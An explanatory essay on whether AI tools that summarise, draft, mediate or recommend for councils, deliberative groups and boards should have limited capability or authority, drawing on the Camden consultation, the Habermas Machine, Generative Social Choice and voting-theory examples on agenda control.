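# Limiting the authority of AI tools that advise groups and democracies

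## What are AI advisory tools, and what would it mean to limit them?

An AI advisory tool informs, summarises, drafts, moderates or recommends for people who are supposed to make a decision themselves. Local councils have tried such tools in public consultations, researchers have built them to write statements that a divided group might accept, and a large American asset manager uses one for advice on shareholder votes. Most recent tools use large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Some philosophers and computer scientists think these tools should remain less capable than the people they serve, have less authority than them, or both.

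In September 2025, for example, the London borough of Camden announced a public conversation about adult social care that would use "the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions (Camden Council, 2025). More than 1,200 people went online and entered 2,235 priorities for what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. Each resident also saw a random selection of other people's answers and agreed or disagreed with them. The survey platform, Remesh, used those reactions to predict how people would vote on answers they had not seen. The priorities became ten themes, which a panel of 41 residents discussed and ranked.

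AI did less of this than the announcement suggested. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), its report on the process, says the council left out the predicted votes because it never resolved its technical queries about them with the supplier. The panel's discussion platform, PSi, came with AI analysis that staff had to check by hand. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the companion report on the results, credits the analysis to the project team and the council's data staff. For the last round, 30 panel members met only on Zoom.

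### What the tools do

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed projects from the year or so after GPT-4 came out in 2023 and found LLMs used in four roles. The simplest is summarising, which helps when a government invites public comment and gets more text than its officials can read well. The Recursive Public project, which grew out of a Taiwanese scheme for public input, used an LLM to pick out the main arguments in an online discussion of AI and group similar ones, as a step towards a list of priorities.

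Aggregating means turning many people's views into one result, or a few. A conventional aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, picks from a fixed list of options, but an LLM can write new ones. In a project called Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 used participants' statements and preferences to write new statements that it predicted would win more support. About 84% of participants said the statement they ended up with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The Habermas Machine, an experimental LLM mediator, also aggregates views by drafting statements for a group.

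In the representing role, the model takes a person's place in a collective decision. With this aim, one team trained LLMs on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict an individual's political preferences. In the facilitating role, the model runs the conversation. The Philippine news organisation Rappler built a chatroom in which an LLM asked focus groups questions, followed up on the answers and then summarised them.

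Other lists divide the roles differently. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists moderation, translation, summarisation, writing assistance and facilitation, but omits aggregating and representing, the two roles in which a model comes closest to deciding something. Lazar and Manuali's list doesn't treat advice to a single participant as a separate role. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) does, describing an assistant that helps people learn individually about the topic and the proposals, even before the group meets.

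Camden's trial included something close to each of these. PSi's analysis features were meant to summarise. Remesh predicted the votes that residents had not cast, and these predictions went into an aggregate. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a blog post from Demos, the think tank that led the wider trial, describes small groups without a human facilitator, in which the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. A tool called KnowMore used a fixed set of trusted documents to answer individual questions, with references.

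### Where they sit in a deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, the computer scientist Grossi (2026) describes online deliberation as a loop with three stages. First, participants submit ideas. Second, the platform collects their attitudes to one another's ideas, for instance as approval or disapproval. In the third stage, which Grossi calls sense-making, the platform turns those attitudes into an overview of where the group stands and shows it to everyone. People respond with new ideas, and the loop starts again.

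The attitudes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each idea. Each cell is 1 for approval, 0 for disapproval, or blank if the person's view is unknown. In a large exercise, nearly all the cells are blank. The table for Camden's first round would have had about 2.7 million cells. If every resident had judged twenty other answers, they would have filled less than 1% of it.

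So an algorithm has to choose which ideas each person sees and often estimate the missing responses. Polis, a widely used platform on which people vote on one another's short statements, fills each gap with the average response to that idea. Remesh uses more elaborate predictions. Grossi thinks either method may be a problem in a democracy, because it attributes to people attitudes they never expressed.

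Even with a full table, different rules can select different ideas. Grossi sets out two ways to choose a small set of ideas that "represents" everybody. Under the first, each participant adds 1 point for the first idea in the set that they support, a half for the second, a third for the next, and so on. Under the second, each participant adds 1 point if the set contains anything they support, and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are 100 participants and room on the screen for three ideas. Sixty people support the same three ideas, 25 support a fourth and 15 support a fifth. The first rule gives its top score, 115, to two of the majority's ideas plus the one that the 25 support, so the screen shows nothing that the other 15 support. The second rule selects one idea from each group, so all 100 participants support something on the screen. Both are reasonable readings of "representative", and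 a participant could not tell from the screen which rule the platform had used.

One-to-one advice is mostly used in the first two stages of the loop, when people work out what to propose and what they think of other proposals. Facilitation keeps those stages moving. Representing fills in the blanks in the table, and summarising and aggregating produce the final picture.

### Capability, formal authority and actual authority

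Capability is how well a tool performs a task, regardless of how much power it has. Formal authority is decision-making power granted by the rules of a process. Actual authority, which economists call "real authority", is the power to determine the result in practice, whether or not the rules grant it.

A tool's capability, actual authority and formal authority can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a council uses a tool to summarise a consultation, but also reads the original answers before voting. If it buys a better model and keeps reading and voting as before, only the tool's capability rises. If it keeps the old model but the councillors get too busy to read the originals, the summary largely settles how they vote, so the tool's actual authority rises even though the rules haven't changed. If the council has adopted the tool's top three themes every time for years,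 and then changes its rules so that those themes go straight into the plan, the tool's formal authority rises but the outcome is the same as it would have been under the old rules.

Something like the second change happened in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. The councillor Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 289-character instruction to write a bill sparing residents the cost of replacing a stolen water meter. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Independent, that he put the text before his 35 colleagues without changing a word or saying where it came from. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that they passed it unanimously and the mayor signed it. ChatGPT had no formal authority, yet it settled the wording of a law and contributed some of the content. Its actual authority was still limited, because Rosário had chosen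 the aim and any councillor could have moved an amendment.

In September 2025, by contrast, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted Diella, a digital assistant on the government's services website, to cabinet minister. DW found that Diella still greeted the website's users with simple answers, so there was little sign there of any new ability.

### From informing to binding

An AI tool's authority can be ranked roughly on a scale of five steps. At the lowest step, the tool informs. KnowMore only answered questions, and panel members could ignore it. At the second step, the tool drafts text, as ChatGPT did in Porto Alegre. People can still reject or rewrite a draft, but they start from its words.

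An advisory tool can also recommend a decision. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had replaced its outside advisers on shareholder votes with an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ. The lawyers Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) note in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the platform will analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

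At the fourth step, the tool sets the default, which takes effect unless somebody acts against it. Proxy IQ would reach this step if its recommendations became votes unless a manager objected. Polis does this on a small scale when it fills in an average for an idea the participant hasn't voted on, since that guess stands until the participant votes.

At the highest level of authority, an AI tool's output is binding. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a board seat with voting rights, as its *First in the Region* (2025) announced. The fund's *Composition of the Fund's Board of Directors* lists SKAI alongside seven humans at the end of that year. SKAI's vote counts under the rules, though the humans can outvote it.

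Diella was meant to go further and award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). But Rama has also said that the government is not delegating final decisions to it, as quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). When he presented a new procurement system, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reported that technology would support every stage of the process while people would still make the decisions. By that description, Diella belongs two or three steps lower than its title suggests.

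### Three forms of the view

The weak form of the view is that a tool's output should never be binding and should take effect only after ratification, meaning approval by the participants. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write that "AI should inform and enable choices, not make them." This rules out SKAI's vote but allows most points on the scale. Defaults are harder to classify because silence counts as approval.

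The middle form keeps the tool out of formal decisions, even as an adviser. Lazar and Manuali take roughly this position. They want LLMs "kept well clear" of formal democratic decision-making but would welcome them in the informal public sphere, the unstructured talk in which citizens find things out, form opinions and hold governments to account. An LLM might help people there by translating official language or by giving less weight to outrage when it sorts a social media feed.

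They concede that the two spheres have no clear boundary, and they think LLMs could one day summarise public comments for governments if researchers first work out what a good summary is. Enríquez and colleagues endorse the same arm's-length rule but also want LLMs to summarise and cluster thousands of contributions. Whether that breaks the rule depends on where a formal decision begins. Camden's residents could not bind the council, but their conclusions were due to go to its cabinet to set the direction of future strategy.

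The strong form holds that a tool should be no more capable than the participants can check. This still lets a tool do work that participants could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. A resident who could never sort 2,235 answers can pull out fifty and see whether each is under a sensible theme. The limit is restrictive where checking is hard, as with a translation from a language that nobody in the room reads, or a claim that no other wording would win more support.

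Grossi comes close to this position. He argues that nobody can in practice replicate the computation behind an LLM's output, so a platform should perhaps prefer a simpler algorithm that gives approximate results, even if an LLM would do better. He makes an exception for frequent, low-stakes decisions. His test is narrower than the strong form, though, because a reader can check a summary against its sources without being able to reproduce how the model wrote it.

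The strong form is also not just a stricter version of the other two. A simple published formula for scoring bids could bind a procurement office and still pass it. Applied to the cases above, the three forms come apart:

| Case | Weak: output never binds | Middle: no part in formal decisions | Strong: no more capable than participants can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowMore answers a panel member's question | Allowed | Depends on whether the panel counts as formal | Allowed, if people can follow the references |
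| ChatGPT drafts a bill | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed, since councillors can read a bill |
| Proxy IQ recommends shareholder votes | Allowed | Ruled out, if the rule extends to companies | Doubtful across 3,000 meetings |
| SKAI votes on a board | Ruled out | Ruled out, if the rule extends to companies | Doubtful, since it draws on board decisions back to 2008 |

### Uselessness and hidden control

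Anyone choosing among these forms has to weigh two worries. One is that a tightly limited tool will be useless. The case for these tools rests largely on how many people they can include. Citizens' assemblies usually seat between 50 and 200 people, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, while software can take in thousands more at little extra cost. Camden had some trouble of this kind. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, the most restricted of its tools, and PSi's analysis saved less work than the council had hoped because staff had to check it. The restrictions may not have caused KnowMore's low use. Residents said variously that they had no time, did not find the tool useful, forgot about it or felt unsure of the interface.

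The other worry is hidden control, where a tool, or whoever sets it up, settles the group's decision in a way its members do not notice or cannot check. Porto Alegre's councillors did not know that AI had been used. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a delicate balance between improving a discussion and "cooking the books", meaning unfairly silencing minority views or supplanting human agency.

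Addressing either worry tends to make the other worse. A summary saves labour because people do not read everything behind it, but they cannot vouch for what they have not read. Camden's staff could go through all 2,235 answers to make sure that the ten themes are fair, but then the software would have saved them very little labour. If they read only the themes, they have to trust whatever produced them.

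## What do these tools add to a group's decision?

Supporters of AI advisory tools expect them to find wording that a divided group can accept, quickly enough for thousands of people to take part. The more the tools add, the more a group loses by limiting them. Much of the evidence on how much they add comes from the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to write statements of common ground. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

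### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the machine as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each person privately before proposing something everyone might accept. The study's groups usually had five members, all UK residents, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, which the other members did not see.

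A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A second, much smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The machine treats the predictions as ballots in a simulated election and keeps only the winner. It repeats this process until it has four winners, chosen from 64 drafts in total. The members see and rank those four, and the winner of their vote goes back to the group.

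Next, each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce a new set of statements in the same way. The members rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated and human votes both use the Schulze method, a rule for turning rankings into a single winner. It starts by comparing every pair of options. An option that beats each of the others head to head wins outright, but sometimes there is no such option because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose nine people rank three statements like this:

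| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has wins of 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, and B's chain back to A through C has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and wins.

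The Schulze method suits AI drafting because a model that writes 16 drafts on one question is likely to produce many near-copies, and under this method near-copies do not split the vote. Suppose five of the nine people favour a compromise and four favour a rival text. If each person votes for one favourite, the compromise wins. If somebody adds a near-copy of the compromise, its supporters may divide three to two, and the rival wins with four. Under the Schulze method, both versions of the compromise still beat the rival by 5 to 4.

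### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received instructions and a bonus for each statement the group liked best, but they were not professionals. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls them untrained. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

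The machine did modestly better than the amateur mediators. The researchers put more weight on its speed, because it produced a statement in seconds while the mediators needed several minutes.

They also measured whether people's views moved closer together. Their score is the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous one scores 100. Across three sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five typically moves it by 40, so this is roughly one net switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison set of 372 people who rated one another's raw opinions instead of the machine's statements, agreement did not change.

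AI may not be the cause of this convergence, since group views converged in a similar way in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation may have this effect whether a human or an AI does it. If they are right, AI's contribution is to make mediation available to groups that could never afford a mediator.

The critiques made a difference too. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it just because of the extra effort they had put in, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions did not use the critiques. Members ranked these below the revisions that did.

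To see whose views the statements reflected, the team converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36. People's own views, however, moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority side in 20 to 26%.

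Those figures are averages, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method easily lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 100 statements, 99 of them neutral and one insulting to a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins, however many neutral statements there are.

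The proposed alternative gives every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A bloc of 30% can rule out a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the example, even a 2% minority could block the insult, because it prefers the other 99% of statements and the threshold for a group its size is 98%. In simulations where ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the voters' preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. An operator could fix this by changing the voting rule, without making the model weaker or stronger.

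In a more realistic trial, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly over three one-hour sessions with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for an asylum policy that made entry easier went from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group could get a statement that repeats its errors.

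All this happened in 2023 with models that are now old. The drafting model was a version of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, and the model that predicted rankings was a fiftieth of its size. The smaller model still predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far larger and newer but had no special training for the task. For this task, at least, data on how people had voted mattered more than general capability.

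### Several statements, or a map

Sometimes several statements are a better goal than one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims to produce a short list of statements that represents different opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In an August 2024 pilot for a revised version of the paper, 100 US residents wrote about abortion and rated some example statements.

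The list was to have five statements for 100 participants, so each statement had to represent 20 people. GPT-4o rated how far each participant shared various views, and a conventional clustering algorithm used those ratings to find like-minded groups. GPT-4o then drafted statements for the groups and predicted how each person would rate every draft on a seven-point scale. In a test on statements that participants had already rated, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. The selection algorithm picked the draft whose 20th-highest predicted rating was greatest, assigned it to the 20 people predicted to like it most, and repeated the process with the other 80.

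If the predictions were perfect, this procedure would mathematically guarantee that no 20 people could all rate the same statement at some level, say "excellently", while all rating their assigned statements below that level. This would hold for any statement that anyone could write. A weaker rule might only require that each person support at least one statement on the list. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) explain the problem with that rule in a sequel, *Generative Social Choice*. If nine people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the weaker rule allows a list with one statement for each view, which makes the two camps look equal.

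Fish and colleagues recruited 100 new participants, who had not written any of the original opinions, to rate the finished list of statements. They then matched 20 participants to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible, and 84% said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This tests whether the list represents the wider public, but the matching also shows the list at its best. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to give GPT-4o all the responses and ask for five statements. Under the same matching, 78% gave their statement one of the top two ratings. A gain of six percentage points is small for so much added complexity, and a different sample could have changed the gap.

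The elaborate method's main advantage is its explicit rules. Fish and colleagues propose a check for high-stakes uses so that "the voters, not machines, have the final word." Participants would vote on the list alongside statements written by other participants, and the group would adopt the list only if no bloc of 20 had a better statement available, by the rule above.

Boehmer and colleagues call the original system largely a proof of concept. Their version works from ordinary text, without a special survey, and lets the operator cap the total length of the list. They tested it on drug reviews and on a Polis discussion, where it beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

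Polis itself instead maps opinion and leaves the writing to participants. The software groups people who voted alike on one another's statements, then shows which statements divide the groups and which appeal to all of them. Researchers call the search for the second kind "bridging". In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) explain that in the simplest version, a statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If 90% of one group and 40% of another approve of a statement, it scores 40. A statement with 70% and 65% approval scores 65 and ranks higher, even if the first group is so much bigger that fewer people approve of it overall.

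Governments in Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in national policymaking. The map Polis produces is easier to check than an AI draft, because a person wrote every statement on it. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by several of the Habermas Machine's developers, points out that votes on short statements can miss people's reasons for voting as they did.

### Larger groups and vaguer statements

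The Habermas Machine selects for group approval, which favours statements that avoid whatever the members disagree about. In groups of five, however, outside raters found its statements more informative than the human mediators'. In one run described in *habermas machine*, a group that disagreed about compulsory voting got a statement proposing that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which no member had suggested. Four of the five ended up against fines for not voting, and the fifth still dissented. The second round changed only minor details.

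Fish and colleagues designed their method to avoid this danger. They rejected a rule under which several partly suitable statements could add up to represent one person, because it would lead to lists of "vague, inoffensive statements". The abortion list was clear. Three of its statements favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The drawback of this clarity is that the list describes a disagreement without resolving it.

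In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine's developers warn that seeking endorsement from a large group might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They had tested the machine only on groups of up to five. For larger groups, they propose working in tiers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, whereas a single summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to inspect.

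With tiers, a view held by 200 people could disappear after the first stage if two of them sit at each table and every table's statement leaves it out. The critiques might prevent this, since they gave minorities more weight in the small groups, but only a trial with many tables could show whether they do.

Participants' time and willingness also limit how far deliberation can scale, even with better software. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that existing tools speed up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some people may not want to take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of ways to scale up deliberation, notes that people in certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, however good its output.

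### Real money and real conflict

Participants in the 2024 experiments had little at stake, because nobody was going to carry out what they agreed. Parisi, Thain and colleagues tested AI facilitation with real money in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, members proposed a split between three charities, talked online for five minutes and then proposed a split again. In the larger of their two studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated some discussions, either by summarising them or by intervening when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Other discussions had no facilitator.

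Neither kind of facilitation significantly increased agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found the discussion more inclusive. However, the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

These results don't overturn the earlier ones. A general-purpose model joining a five-minute chat is very different from a specially trained one that collects private opinions and critiques. Every group also had a reason to agree without help, since more agreement gave its choices more weight in the final payout. But the study shows that people's liking for a process is weak evidence that it has improved anything, and the Habermas Machine's 56% measures liking. Its eight-point rise in agreement is better evidence of an effect on the group.

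From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues tried their method in a far harder setting, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza each held a separate dialogue before all three groups came together. Participants answered questions on Remesh and judged one another's answers. The team used bridging scores to find the answers most likely to appeal to every side, and GPT-4 models to turn those answers into polished statements that kept the participants' wording where possible. Human experts reviewed the drafts, and the participants voted on them. The joint process produced five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

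This is good evidence that the method can work during a war, with participants who have reason to distrust each other. It is weaker evidence about what AI contributed, because peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement and the project included no comparison with human drafters. Konya and colleagues call it a case study, not research. The United Nations had already run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti, so the platform did not need LLMs to be useful.

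Camden's consultation was the first trial in Waves, a €1 million project led by Demos to find out whether AI can help many more citizens shape decisions. The trial saved disappointingly little time, which may partly reflect the small number of answers. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 2,235 in a little over six hours. Reading 100,000 would take about seven working weeks, and sorting them would take longer still. So AI saves much more time in national consultations than in a single borough's. The risk of error also matters more in national consultations, because staff can't check everything and, as Enríquez and colleagues warn, LLM summaries often underrepresent minority views.

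### Whether private mediation is deliberation

Deliberation involves exchanging reasons, but users of the Habermas Machine never speak to one another and see other members' reasons only as the machine restates them. The 2024 experiments cannot show that this works better than talking, because people in the comparison groups rated one another's written opinions but could not ask questions or reply.

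One philosophical objection is that the machine is designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. In Volpe's reading, the right kind of discussion requires some existing consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable text may then cut short the process in which people work out their own positions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree.

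That answers the objection that the machine manufactures unanimity, but it doesn't show that people have reasoned with each other. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI support for deliberation, argue that understanding other people and changing one's mind are slow by nature. They want AI to make information easier to get without reducing the time people spend thinking. By that standard, 15 minutes per question may be too short, even if participants like the result. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine CACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

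In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers concede that private mediation mostly leaves out the trust and empathy that people can build face to face, and they think it is an open question whether an agreement will last without them. But people may be franker when their opinions are anonymous, and a confident speaker cannot dominate a group that never meets. How much the loss matters depends on the group's purpose. A committee that needs an agreed text may not need its members to trust each other more, but two communities in conflict probably do need to build trust.

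The two approaches can also be combined. The developers suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's first drafts before the group sees them, and they want the machine to be used within a larger process that includes expert testimony. Konya and colleagues' project already combined software with conversation. The peacebuilders ended each of its four rounds by discussing the statements they had just voted on.

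## How can a tool that only advises control the result?

People who use the Habermas Machine vote freely, but only on the four statements that the software picks from its 64 drafts. Their vote shows that they prefer the winner to three alternatives, but not what they would have thought of the other 60 drafts or of a statement that nobody wrote. Lazar and Manuali see the same weakness in the lists from *Generative Social Choice*, because participants who approved of their list might have liked another one more.

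A better test of control is to keep everyone's views fixed and change something about the tool, such as its instructions, scoring rule or the order in which it presents options. If the result stays roughly the same, the participants controlled it, but if it changes, the tool's settings determined it, even if everyone voted freely and the tool told them nothing false.

No process passes this test perfectly. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that every picture of what a group wants, including an ordinary opinion poll, depends on design choices, and that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. If they are right, nobody can measure a tool's distortion against what the group "really" wants, but it is still possible to measure how much the result depends on choices that participants did not make and cannot see.

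### What participants see

When there are more ideas than anyone can read, software has to choose who sees what. Grossi compares this to the rules of order in a parliament. Some platforms show everyone the same ranked list. Polis sends different statements to different people, and a statement's rank affects how likely people are to see it. In both cases the algorithm is supposed to favour ideas that help the discussion, but researchers have not yet settled how to define that mathematically.

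Chance alone can affect which answers people see. Suppose each of the 1,200 residents in Camden's consultation had judged 20 random answers out of the 2,235. Each answer would have had about 11 judges. If exactly half of all residents agreed with an answer, there would still be a one-in-nine chance that three or fewer of its 11 judges did. A platform that then showed popular answers more often would give such an unlucky answer few chances to recover. Giving extra exposure to ideas that few people have seen, which Grossi mentions as a possible goal, would make such accidents rarer.

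A summary has more power than a ranking because many readers will read nothing else. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the largest measurement of what summaries lose, tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote about ten public questions. The researchers also had 4,500 people rate AI summaries and used the ratings to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures a given person's opinion.

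To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries captured the opinions of those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then defined minorities a second way, using software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked people at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

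A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and the worst of the 18 models. So in the worst case, holding an unusual view put a person at about the same disadvantage as having the weakest model write the summary instead of the strongest. Even the better models all covered the self-described minority less well. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

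The small model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, so some of the gap may come from the scoring rather than the summaries. The two definitions also picked out almost entirely different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitant answers, such as saying they needed more data, and a human summariser might have left those out too. The software found people with rare arguments who did not think of themselves as unusual, including one who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race. Contrary to one fear, changing the order in which the models read the opinions made no meaningful difference.

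Lazar and Manuali review other evidence that LLMs summarise common points well and rare ones badly. A rare point might be the one brilliant idea in a consultation, or a warning from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. Researchers also found that LLMs often made subtle but significant changes of meaning when summarising public comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Someone who reads only the summary cannot detect either kind of error.

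Human officials also leave things out and have political opinions. Lazar and Manuali reply that different officials have different biases, which partly cancel out, and that officials can be held accountable for their mistakes. If thousands of consultations rely on one model, they all get the same bias. A second AI summary is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because if both models neglect minorities, their summaries will agree. Someone from the minority who can read the original comments would be a better check.

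### Which statements get written

A group can choose only from the statements it is given. Tessler and colleagues did little to ensure that the Habermas Machine's drafts covered a range of views. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges, they only stopped it from proposing exactly the same statement twice. Sixteen drafts can therefore all be versions of one compromise. A vote among them would be fair, but it would mostly decide the wording.

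The drafts may also suit some political groups better than others. Lazar and Manuali cite several studies that found political bias in LLMs, and they expect this bias to affect summaries. But a model that leans one way when asked for its own opinion might still report other people's opinions fairly. Chooi and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on a group's decision. They had an LLM play 100 voters with detailed invented biographies, and asked a GPT model to write common-ground statements for them. They scored the statements by the proportional veto, which lets a bloc rule out statements in proportion to its size. A score of 0 means no bloc could veto the statement, and higher scores are worse.

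The model read 20 people's views and then wrote a statement on abortion. With a politically mixed group, its statements scored 0.006 on average, where lower is better. When all the voters were conservatives, the same method scored 0.23, worse than the 0.18 that picking one of the voters' own statements at random would have scored. Giving the model the voters' biographies improved its score to 0.11, but a voting rule built around the veto scored 0.001 by choosing from statements the voters already had.

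Abortion was the extreme case. On the other five topics, the AI statements did at least slightly better than a random pick for conservative voters. Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble with any group skewed towards one ideology, because developers train LLMs to suit the general population, so the result doesn't prove that the model leans left. The conservatives were also simulated, and an LLM may caricature them. Still, the experiment shows how a drafting tool could serve a typical group well but an atypical one badly, even with the same instructions.

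An AI tool that drafts the options has considerably less influence when participants can add their own statements to the ballot. Lazar and Manuali think that open political debate already produces enough proposals, which suggests that AI drafts would have less influence there than in a closed session where the tool writes every option. The right to add options gives less protection if nobody has time to use it, or if the software decides how many people see the additions.

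### The order of votes

Suppose a group has three options and three equally large blocs. One bloc ranks them a, b, c, from best to worst. Another ranks them b, c, a, and the last ranks them c, a, b. Two-thirds of the group prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. If the group votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

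| First vote | Second vote | Result if people vote for the option they prefer | Result if people think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against c | Winner against a | a | c |
| c against a | Winner against b | b | a |
| a against b | Winner against c | c | b |

If people simply vote for the option they prefer, whichever option joins last wins. If they think ahead, the result changes. In the first row, they can see that b would lose to a in the second vote, while c would beat a. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between a and c, and c wins. Whoever sets the order can still produce any result, as long as they know how the group will vote.

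The order of the votes can even make a group choose something that every member likes less than another option. Suppose there is a fourth option, d, which everyone ranks just below c. In the first vote, b beats c. Then a beats b, and finally d beats a by two to one. A clear majority backs the winner of each vote, but the group ends up with d even though every member prefers c.

This problem also arises outside neatly arranged examples. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved a general theorem about majority votes between two options at a time. It assumes that the options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as spending on home care and spending on care homes, and that each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Under these assumptions, either some option can withstand a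 challenge from every other, or all points are "in the same cycle set", as the explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* puts it, which means that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

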